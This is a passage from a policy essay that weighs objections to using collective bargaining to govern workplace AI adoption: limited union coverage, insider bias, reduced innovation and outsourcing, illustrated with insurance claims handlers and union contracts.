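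The most obvious objection to relying on collective bargaining is that it covers too few workers. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organise where exposure to AI is highest and membership is lowest, which implies that current contracts miss many of the workers most at risk. Making it easier to organise would help only gradually. Industry-wide agreements could spread faster and would stop insurers from competing to offer the weakest protection, but American law gives unions no general way to impose them.

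Bargaining can also favour current staff over newcomers. In a study of industrial robots in Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturers largely kept their existing workers, often in new jobs, and hired fewer young people. Claims handlers might vote for a similar deal, as they might under group ownership. But unions can also bargain for newcomers. The writers' 2026 agreement extends a rule requiring many television series to keep at least two writers besides the showrunner during production, which gives those writers a chance to learn how a series is made. An insurance workers' union could ask for one trainee for every ten handlers.

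Unions might also slow down useful technology. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared US firms where a union narrowly won an election with firms where it narrowly lost. Three years later, the firms with a new union produced 8.7% fewer patents. Patents measure invention rather than the use of AI, but the result is a reason to take the risk seriously. The dockworkers' ban could be especially harmful because it rules out machines regardless of what they can do. A duty to bargain earlier might make such bans less common, since unions that expect a say in how employers introduce AI have less reason to forbid it.

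Employers can also outsource the work. An American insurer could send claims to a contractor in Manila and train the agent on recordings made there. If it did so mainly to save on wages, *Fibreboard* would require it to bargain with the union first, but it could go ahead if the talks deadlocked. A union can prevent this only by winning a contract clause against outsourcing, and even that won't stop a non-union competitor from using the same contractor and charging customers less.
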